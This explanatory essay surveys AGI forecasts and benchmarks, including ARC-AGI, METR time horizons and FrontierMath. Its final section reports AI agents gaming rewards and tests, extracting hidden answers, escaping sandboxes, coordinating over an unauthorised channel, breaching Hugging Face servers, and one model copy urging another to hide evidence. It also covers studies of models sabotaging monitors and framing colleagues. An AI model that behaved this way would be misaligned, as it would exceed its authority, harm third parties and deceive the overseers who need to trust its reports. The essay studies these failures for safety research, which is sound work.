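The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts' forecasts together imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 percent), although medians from different people don't combine exactly.

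The panel's questions also have weaknesses. In 2025, the institute offered three scenarios for progress by 2030. Even the "slow" scenario had machines doing standard household and factory jobs, so panelists who expected less progress had no suitable option.

These forecasters have also tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6 percent. Models from two companies reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from more recent results that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. But forecasters who were wrong about a mathematics test could still be right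 about AGI if such tests are a poor guide to it.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of forecasters. All five had shortened their estimates in recent years, and none seemed especially reliable. The review concludes that the forecasts neither rule out AGI before 2030 nor give good reason to rely on it arriving by then.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agrees with the sceptics that AI lacks several abilities, but he still expects AGI soon. In April 2026 he listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the unsolved problems. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he had said it was five to ten years away. Hassabis has a commercial interest and has admitted that some of his urgent language was meant to get governments' and the public's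 attention. His position is still coherent, because the missing abilities may not take long to develop.

### ARC-AGI and Chollet's prediction

Some critics have named tests that they expect current methods to fail. Chollet's ARC-AGI is the best known. In the first version, from 2019, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. Each task has its own rule and requires only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and objects, so memorised facts should be of little use.

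Chollet expected scaled-up language models to do badly. In his view, such a model stores a vast number of patterns from its training text and answers by combining nearby ones. More training adds patterns, but a new task needs a small program that isn't among them, and the model has no way to construct one. In a 2024 podcast he said that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", because language models drew attention away from other ideas and companies stopped publishing their research. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the remark in October 2026, but Chollet made it before most of the results below.

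For pretraining alone, the prediction was largely correct. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020, and GPT-4.5, a far larger model released in early 2025, scored about 10 percent. Reward training raised scores further. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model trained without sample solutions, scored 14 percent, about three times as much as GPT-4o. A preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent in December 2024, and 88 percent with 172 times as much computing power.

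Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough and treated it as a new kind of system, one that adapts to a task while working on it. Its results are therefore consistent with his claim about pretrained language models. But this distinction does not support the argument's second step, which concerns all optimisation against a score or a reward, because OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason.

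The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, then released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids but often combines several rules. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions, in which the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. These are the best scores at different dates, in percent:

| Test | Date | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3.0 |
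| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | 92.5 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | March 2026 | 0.50 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | July 2026 | 30.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7 |

The first ARC-AGI-3 figure was revised after the launch. At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 0.26 percent for the best model and 100 percent for people. The human score means people could solve every game, not that an average person would score 100 percent. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

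High scores can come partly from familiarity with the test. ARC Prize (2025) describes a Gemini model that referred to the correct ARC colours in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* (January 2026) that the reasoning of leading models was still fundamentally limited by the knowledge covered in their training. The ARC-AGI-3 results are harder to explain this way because the games used for official scores are not public, though developers can practise on the public games or build similar ones.

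### The two harnesses

The 62.7 percent score is from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which also scored 99.9 percent on the same games. The scores differ because the two runs used different harnesses, the programs that show the model each screen and pass its moves back to the game.

OpenAI had investigated the standard harness in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol did unexpectedly badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found two causes. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and short notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long records instead (compaction), Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model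 wrote a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize now reports results with both arrangements. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, in percent, for different settings of how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
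| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Astra scored higher at its lowest setting with the adapter than at its highest setting without it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes that the scaffolding mattered more than the reasoning. TNW also notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent on that same harness.

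TNW's headline overstates the evidence. The adapter returns the model's own earlier thinking to it, and contains no rules of the games or program for solving them. Sol had the same kind of help and scored only 38.3 percent, although on the public games, so most of the ability must come from Astra itself. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, who also remember their thinking between moves.

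Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a stronger complaint, that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. ARC Prize's description does not support this for ARC-AGI-3, since the adapter changes what information the model retains. But outsiders cannot read the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so they can't check everything that happens between moves.

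Astra also learned the games quickly. With the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage here. These results are direct evidence against the claim that current models can't learn efficiently in an unfamiliar setting, at least within one session and in a small world with fixed rules.

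The result does not settle the matter by Chollet's measure, which accounts for everything a system knew and practised beforehand. The action count starts when the game starts, so it leaves out Astra's training. People also bring years of experience to a new game, so a fair comparison would have to include both that experience and Astra's training.

### Added search, tools and symbols

Marcus, who has long wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic systems, attributes such successes to that combination instead. In a 2025 essay about o3 and xAI's Grok 4, he wrote that companies had quietly vindicated him by letting their models write and run code. In September 2026 he disputed that Astra is AGI.

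Many AI products depend on symbolic machinery. Coding agents, for example, rely on a Python interpreter. Chollet and colleagues found something similar in the 2025 ARC Prize contest. They call the year's main theme the "refinement loop", in which a system proposes a program for a task, gets feedback and improves the program. According to ARC Prize, one such loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 percent, but the cost per task rose from $0.81 to about $31. The Decoder likewise attributes the saturation of the first two ARC tests largely to scaffolding.

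Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims an even larger effect. It reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16 percent. This is the vendor's own result, and the two scores may come from different sets of games.

The International Mathematical Olympiad provides a cleaner test of Marcus's claim. In 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard with help from symbolic components. AlphaProof wrote formal proofs for a program to check, and AlphaGeometry 2 included a symbolic reasoning engine. These components turned out to be unnecessary for this task a year later, when models from OpenAI and DeepMind reached gold-medal standard by writing ordinary mathematical prose. OpenAI said that its model used no tools. DeepMind's model explored several solutions in parallel, a form of search,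 but had no separate symbolic engine.

The ARC-AGI-3 results fit the same pattern. In one test, Astra could run code, and it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against the screen. But ARC Prize lists this test separately from the two main harnesses, which only manage the model's memory. In the standard harness, Astra kept notes in an algebraic shorthand it invented while playing. One entry, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", recorded a sequence of changes to two mechanisms.

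Marcus could reply that a system which writes algebra and builds maze solvers is doing what he always said was necessary. That is a reasonable description of Astra's behaviour, but a weaker objection to the training method, because the network learned to write the notation through parameter optimisation, without any engineer building it in.

### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, shows how hard it can be to tell a limit of the models from a limit of the test. The researchers gave models puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

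"The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 paper from Apple, compared reasoning models with ordinary language models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, both kinds failed completely. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less, although they had tokens left. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Gary Marcus called the paper a possible "knockout blow" for language models.

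Alex Lawsen, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, replied within days in a comment written with Claude Opus. It made three main objections:

1. The models had to write out every move. Fifteen discs need 32,767 moves, and at ten tokens a move that is far more than some of the models could write.
2. Some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. With a boat for three, no solution exists for six or more pairs of travellers, but the researchers still counted these as failures.
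3. When asked for a short program that would print the moves, several models solved the 15-disc puzzle correctly.

Lawsen later said the comment had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. Its second objection is still decisive for those puzzles. The first explains much less, because models were already failing at around ten discs, where the solution has 1,023 moves and takes about 10,000 tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a July 2025 study, partly supported both sides. Models solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, and not only because of the answer's length.

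Compounding errors can explain some of the collapse. A model that is 99.9 percent accurate per move completes 1,023 moves without a mistake in 36 percent of attempts, but a model that is 99 percent accurate does so in only 0.003 percent. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used many copies of a small language model to solve the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves. Each copy received the current position and the procedure and chose a single move. The copies voted until one move was clearly ahead.

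This shows that the failure was not a fixed limit on systems built from language models. It doesn't show that the small model could plan the whole solution, because people supplied the procedure and divided up the work. Apple's experiments were good evidence of a weakness in the models of early 2025, but they could not show how long it would last.

### FrontierMath and open problems

Competition problems and puzzles are much easier than research. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, built FrontierMath to test models on problems closer to mathematical research. Its hardest section, Tier 4, contains problems that would take specialists weeks to solve, but each has an answer that a program can check. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised set. The model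 later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch corrected errors that affected 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems. In the original set, a correct answer would have been marked wrong wherever the official answer was wrong. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and had access to many of the problems and solutions, though Epoch kept some back. These facts make the exact improvement uncertain, but they hardly explain a rise of more than 90 points.

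Unsolved problems are a better test, because no answer can have leaked into the training data. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #189* in October 2026 that OpenAI had released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, after an average of about three hours of computing per problem. In *AI #196*, published in November, he credited Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic later cut the formal version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

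Mowshowitz is a commentator reporting other people's announcements, so mathematicians still need to confirm these claims. A formal proof is easier to confirm than most research, since a program can check every step, leaving people to check that the formal statement means what it should. If even a good part of this work is correct, models trained in this way can do more than reproduce what people have already found. But mathematics suits these models unusually well because, as Sutton told Patel, its consequences can be computed.

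### METR's time horizons

METR tries to measure ability on a scale that is easier to relate to ordinary work. It introduced the 50 percent time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Skilled people do a set of tasks while METR times them, and AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 percent. With β at 0.6, a model whose horizon is 10 hours would complete 80 percent of two-hour tasks but only 23 percent of 40-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in the time a person would need for the task. The agent itself may work for only a few minutes, and the horizon does not measure how long it can work without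 a mistake.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. GPT-5 reached 214 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. Recent estimates of the doubling time are around four months. At that rate, a horizon grows eightfold in a year.

By spring 2026, the tasks had become too short to measure the models' abilities well. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and said any measurement beyond that was unreliable. When nearly all the tasks are easy for a model, small changes in the fitted curve produce large changes in the horizon. In June, the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR (2026) treated the model's attempts to cheat.

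In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). It also concludes that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding. When models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, a skill that METR (2026) had already included in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

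Critics have long complained that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* sets out the case. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their jobs, and finds that models manage much shorter tasks there than METR's curve suggests. He also finds that the length of task models completed 80 percent of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the curve predict.

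The success rates in such records can understate progress, because employees choose what to give the model and may give it harder work as it improves. Naam's evidence is still closer than METR's original tasks to what most people want to know, and the November update is consistent with that evidence.

METR has also tried to measure how much AI speeds up AI development, by examining internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain. It saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this.

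The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Readers also have to take much of the assessment on trust, because METR acknowledges in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. If the estimate is roughly right, forecasts that assume a constant rate of progress are too late, and a list of components missing today could become outdated sooner than such a list would have a few years ago.

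### Memory, physical work and judgement

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the test would not prove that AGI had arrived, and it does not call Astra AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals. The same caution applies to every test that a program can mark.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a broader standard in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), and Marcus is among its many authors. They define AGI as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and they use a psychological theory of human abilities to divide it into ten parts worth 10 points each:

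| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models in the table scored zero for storing new long-term memories, the problem of continual learning, a gap that a test of mathematics or puzzles would miss. Astra's preserved reasoning wouldn't necessarily change that score, because remembering a game while playing it is different from remembering the lessons from it a month later.

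The separate scores are more informative than the total. The total depends on a choice to weight all the abilities equally, and a system could reach 90 while lacking one ability that most jobs depend on. GPT-5 is well behind the leading models of late 2026, so its score of 57 doesn't describe current AI. The score for reasoning about new problems rose from 0 to 7 in about two and a half years, and ARC-AGI-2 scores rose by nearly 90 points in the following year.

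This table and the tests in this section do not cover physical skill. Someone who counts plumbing or nursing as part of general intelligence has good reason to think it is further away than one would guess from mathematics scores. V-JEPA 2's robot tests involved only moving a cup or a box. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition excludes occupations that are mainly physical, while AI Impacts' question about all occupations includes them, which may explain part of the gap between their forecast dates.

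Office work can be hard to automate too. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, published GDPx, a test made up of long tasks from 11 fields. The tasks are set in realistic working environments, where an agent may have to find what it needs among thousands of files. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12 percent, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6 percent. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini scored above zero in finance.

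Those figures probably understate the leading models' abilities. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters stopped Opus 5.5 and Astra from doing some of the work, and Astra ranks first if the three affected fields are excluded. The firms that wrote the tasks sell training data to AI companies, so they profit from showing where models fail. Developers can also buy such data and train on it, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 percent to 62.7 percent in about six months. But the tasks in all 11 GDPx fields are ones that someone found a way to score.

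It may take years to judge whether a research question was well chosen. METR's staff could decide that a proposed test was useless, but expert opinions like these are too slow and too few to train a model the way a proof checker can. Newer models also do not always improve in every respect. In December, thezvi's *AI #197* described GPT-6.2 Astra as more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many practical ways. That is one experienced user's impression, but for work without a clear score there is often little better evidence.

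## Reward hacking and unauthorised actions in current systems

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, when they were supposed to be taking a test. OpenAI had not asked for this and learned of it about a week later. Because the agents acted against their operators' intentions, this was a control failure by the definition given at the start, even though few people call Sol generally intelligent. It is harder to say whether training on rewards helped to cause it, or whether OpenAI had simply contained the agents poorly.

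### How rewards can favour cheating

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the designers did not want. Suppose a developer trains a model to repair software, and gives a reward of 1 whenever the program passes a set of tests. Real repairs pass in 30 percent of attempts. Code written only to satisfy the tests passes in 90 percent. If the model writes such code in just 5 percent of its attempts, the average reward is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.47. GRPO, the method described earlier, then gives the two approaches these average advantages:

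- Real repairs: (0.30 − 0.33)/0.47 = −0.06
- Test-only code: (0.90 − 0.33)/0.47 = +1.21

Training therefore makes the test-only code more common. Once it accounts for half of all attempts, the average advantage of a real repair is down to −0.61, so the shift speeds up. The calculation is the same whether or not the model wants to cheat or knows that it is cheating.

Whether training encourages hacks depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. If real repairs passed 95 percent of the time, the same training would discourage the test-only code. If a task is impossible, only hacks can earn a reward.

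OpenAI found examples of this when it reviewed its own training runs for its technical report on the July breach. One agent had to recreate a software library by comparing its version's outputs with those of a hidden original. It found a flaw in the set-up, got hold of the original and submitted an exact copy. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no function for setting one. The agent took control of the computer it was running on and changed the time directly. Both agents earned a reward. The review also found that cheating became more common over the course of the training runs behind the July breach, and that in at least one of them agents increasingly probed their surroundings without authorisation.

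OpenAI writes that it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. This offers limited reassurance, since it noticed these particular hacks only after the breach. It also says that most of the cheating consisted of finding answers on public websites or in a project's history. Users often want an agent to find such shortcuts, which makes it hard to write a rule against them.

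### Correct rewards and unintended aims

A system can learn the wrong aim even when the reward is correct. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a well-known example from a simple video game. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin. The reward measured what the researchers wanted, but both aims earned the same amount during training, so training did not favour the intended one.

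Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that a system trained on rewards will not necessarily want reward, as a person might want money. People often assume that it will, which Turner says confuses the training procedure with the trained system. A reward arrives after an action and changes the weights, which strengthens whatever computation led to the action. The result is a set of habits, and the network may contain no representation of reward at all.

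Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. If the task is to eat pizza, such an agent would choose the reward over the pizza. He does not expect ordinary training to produce this preference. In a later note, he limited the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which include GRPO. The argument therefore does not cover an agent that predicts its future rewards and plans to increase them.

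If Turner is right, a developer cannot infer a system's aims from its reward. The system need not end up fixated on its own score, but even a flawless reward would not guarantee good aims. Language models complicate his argument because their training data includes a great deal about graders and tests, so they could learn to aim at a grader's approval. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a joint study with OpenAI, explains why this is hard to detect. A model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers therefore train a model on invented documents about what its grader rewards, choose claims that conflict with what users or developers want, and measure whether the model follows the grader or those users or developers.

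### Whether cheating leads to other misbehaviour

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests might do nothing worse than that. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their models went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights or its training environments, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried it at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. The design, which they took from Anthropic, has four steps:

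1. The researchers inform a model about certain ways of cheating, either in its prompt or by training it on invented articles that describe them.
2. They train it with rewards on programming tasks that allow those cheats.
3. They check whether it learns to cheat.
4. They test its behaviour elsewhere, for example whether it would disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague.

The institute used two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, with between 7 and 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four learned to use them in most runs. After training on about 70,000 invented articles, with no mention of cheating in the prompt, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did. These are the rates of misbehaviour in the four runs that learned from the articles, in percent:

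| Run | Alignment questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 | 12.8 |
| Olmo 7B, second | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Olmo 32B, first | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| Olmo 32B, second | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 5.7 |

The test for framing a colleague dominates the averages, accounting for 10.8 of the 12.8 points in the first run. Golechha and colleagues also trained control models on the same tasks with the cheats disabled. The larger Olmo model misbehaved significantly more than its control. The difference was less clear for the smaller model because its control had also become slightly worse.

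Two of the models, unlike Anthropic's, misbehaved more after training on the articles alone, before they had received any reward, so some of the effect may come from reading about cheating. The institute's results are good evidence that models readily learn to cheat when cheating is rewarded, even if they are told not to, but only weak evidence that cheating leads to general misbehaviour. They do not refute Anthropic's finding, since the models and the training differed.

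Anthropic's proposed remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits or requests the cheat. Anthropic hopes that a model which cheats with permission will not learn to disregard what people want. When the institute tried it, the prompt that requested cheating produced the highest average rate of misbehaviour, as a reader of Golechha and colleagues' article pointed out. The reader and the researchers agreed that low rates and wide margins of error made it hard to conclude much from this.

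They also found that when training included a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the models more often worked on a real solution in their written reasoning but then submitted a hack. Developers who monitored only the reasoning would have missed these hacks.

### An evaluation that cheating made unreadable

Cheating also affects how well outsiders can measure a model's abilities. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June on the software tasks behind its time horizons. It counts as cheating any attempt to exploit bugs in the test environment or to use a strategy that the task forbids. Sol tried, for instance, to uncover hidden tests and to extract hidden source code that contained the answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness, and got three very different results:

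| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Leaving out the attempts makes the estimate very uncertain because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for a model this capable. The wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so Sol's cheating rate could differ under other instructions.

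METR found the openness of the cheating somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had noticed the bad behaviour and told METR about it, which suggests that it would also notice worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR partly credits OpenAI's practice of not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training might teach a model to hide its intentions. If later models appeared much better behaved, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. This worry has some basis, because in one incident OpenAI shared, a copy of the model tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

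OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says the approval process changed none of its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, the agents were supposed to be taking a test called ExploitGym. It gives a model software with a known weakness, which the model has to exploit to retrieve a secret string, the flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it switched off the filters that normally block such work. The company ran tens of thousands of agents at once, some for several days, in sandboxes that were supposed to isolate them from the internet and from each other.

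Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the events. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of what individual agents had thought and done. Their account and OpenAI's give this sequence:

1. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages for other agents on a shared internal server. Within hours, more than 50 were using it.
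2. By the next day, agents had reached the internet.
3. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and shared them.
4. On 11 July, agents used flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on its servers, and hundreds of others joined in.
5. On 12 July, many of the agents stopped for reasons that remain unknown. Hugging Face locked out the rest the day after.
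6. On 19 July, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network, and on 20 July it connected this with the breach.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account at another company to store material, and took over parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had notified law enforcement of the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

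OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think that most of them were looking for information about the scoring program. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed that the program would read their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in learning about the program, and this was the main motive for about 60. In fact, OpenAI did not check the records for this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

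In the records, many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. This contradicts an early report by Fortune (2026), which suggested that the agents may not have thought of their work as cheating. One agent declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. These concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only three to six considered alerting a human, and none did.

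The agents' behaviour partly fits Turner's argument. Hundreds of them worked for days on fooling a scorer, which looks like pursuit of reward. But several gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments that could help only the others, which a pure reward optimizer would not do. Habits of persistence, cooperation and looking for loopholes describe the behaviour better than a single desire for a high score.

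These findings about motives are less certain than the sequence of events. The records were too long for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and classify them. They found that Sol made errors and interpreted the agents' behaviour too charitably, and they had no time to check the counts of motives in detail.

### Weak containment or trained habits

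Some people, including LeCun, blame the sandboxes, and much of the evidence supports this view. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs of trouble and failed to act on others. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an earlier ExploitGym run, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the shared server. Two days later, it restarted the tests with new restrictions, which proved too weak. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

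The agents were able to get out because the sandbox was weak, but OpenAI's report attributes their attempts to training. Besides the rewarded cheating and probing, OpenAI found that agents had learned to cooperate through improvised channels, probably because it had trained them to work together using an official tool. Over one training run, such contacts stayed about equally common but became more serious. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so this explanation rests on OpenAI's own review. The company has little reason to invent such a finding, though it may not have found everything.

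The two explanations also overlap. The research model behind most of the attack was partly trained while agents could reach the internet and each other through the same shared server. OpenAI had not closed this leak, so it became part of the environment in which the model learned what works. Better containment during training would have prevented the escape and kept the model from learning some of what it learned there.

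In one of OpenAI's experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers use. The tendency therefore depends on the circumstances, and ordinary users face much less of it than the July figures suggest. But if 700 agents would have joined an attack without those instructions and software, a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven, and in July a single agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others.

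OpenAI's response addresses both explanations. It stopped all training and use of the research model, removed the shared server from its test environment and tightened the network. Staff who receive a serious alert should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In training, OpenAI is adding reward models that penalise unsafe behaviour. These penalties are also part of the reward, so a model could learn to avoid them without behaving better, an outcome METR warned about in June.

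The July breach is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave. If the "tens of thousands" of agents in those tests numbered at least 20,000, no more than 6 percent used the message board. The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had removed the safeguards, given the agents hacking tasks, many of them impossible, and let some work far longer than its products allow. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to join the board. An agent that books travel or edits spreadsheets may behave quite differently.

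It is just as hard to predict what more capable systems will do. They may have less to gain from cheating because they can solve more tasks honestly, but they may also find more loopholes and hide their use of them better. The incidents so far are compatible with both possibilities.

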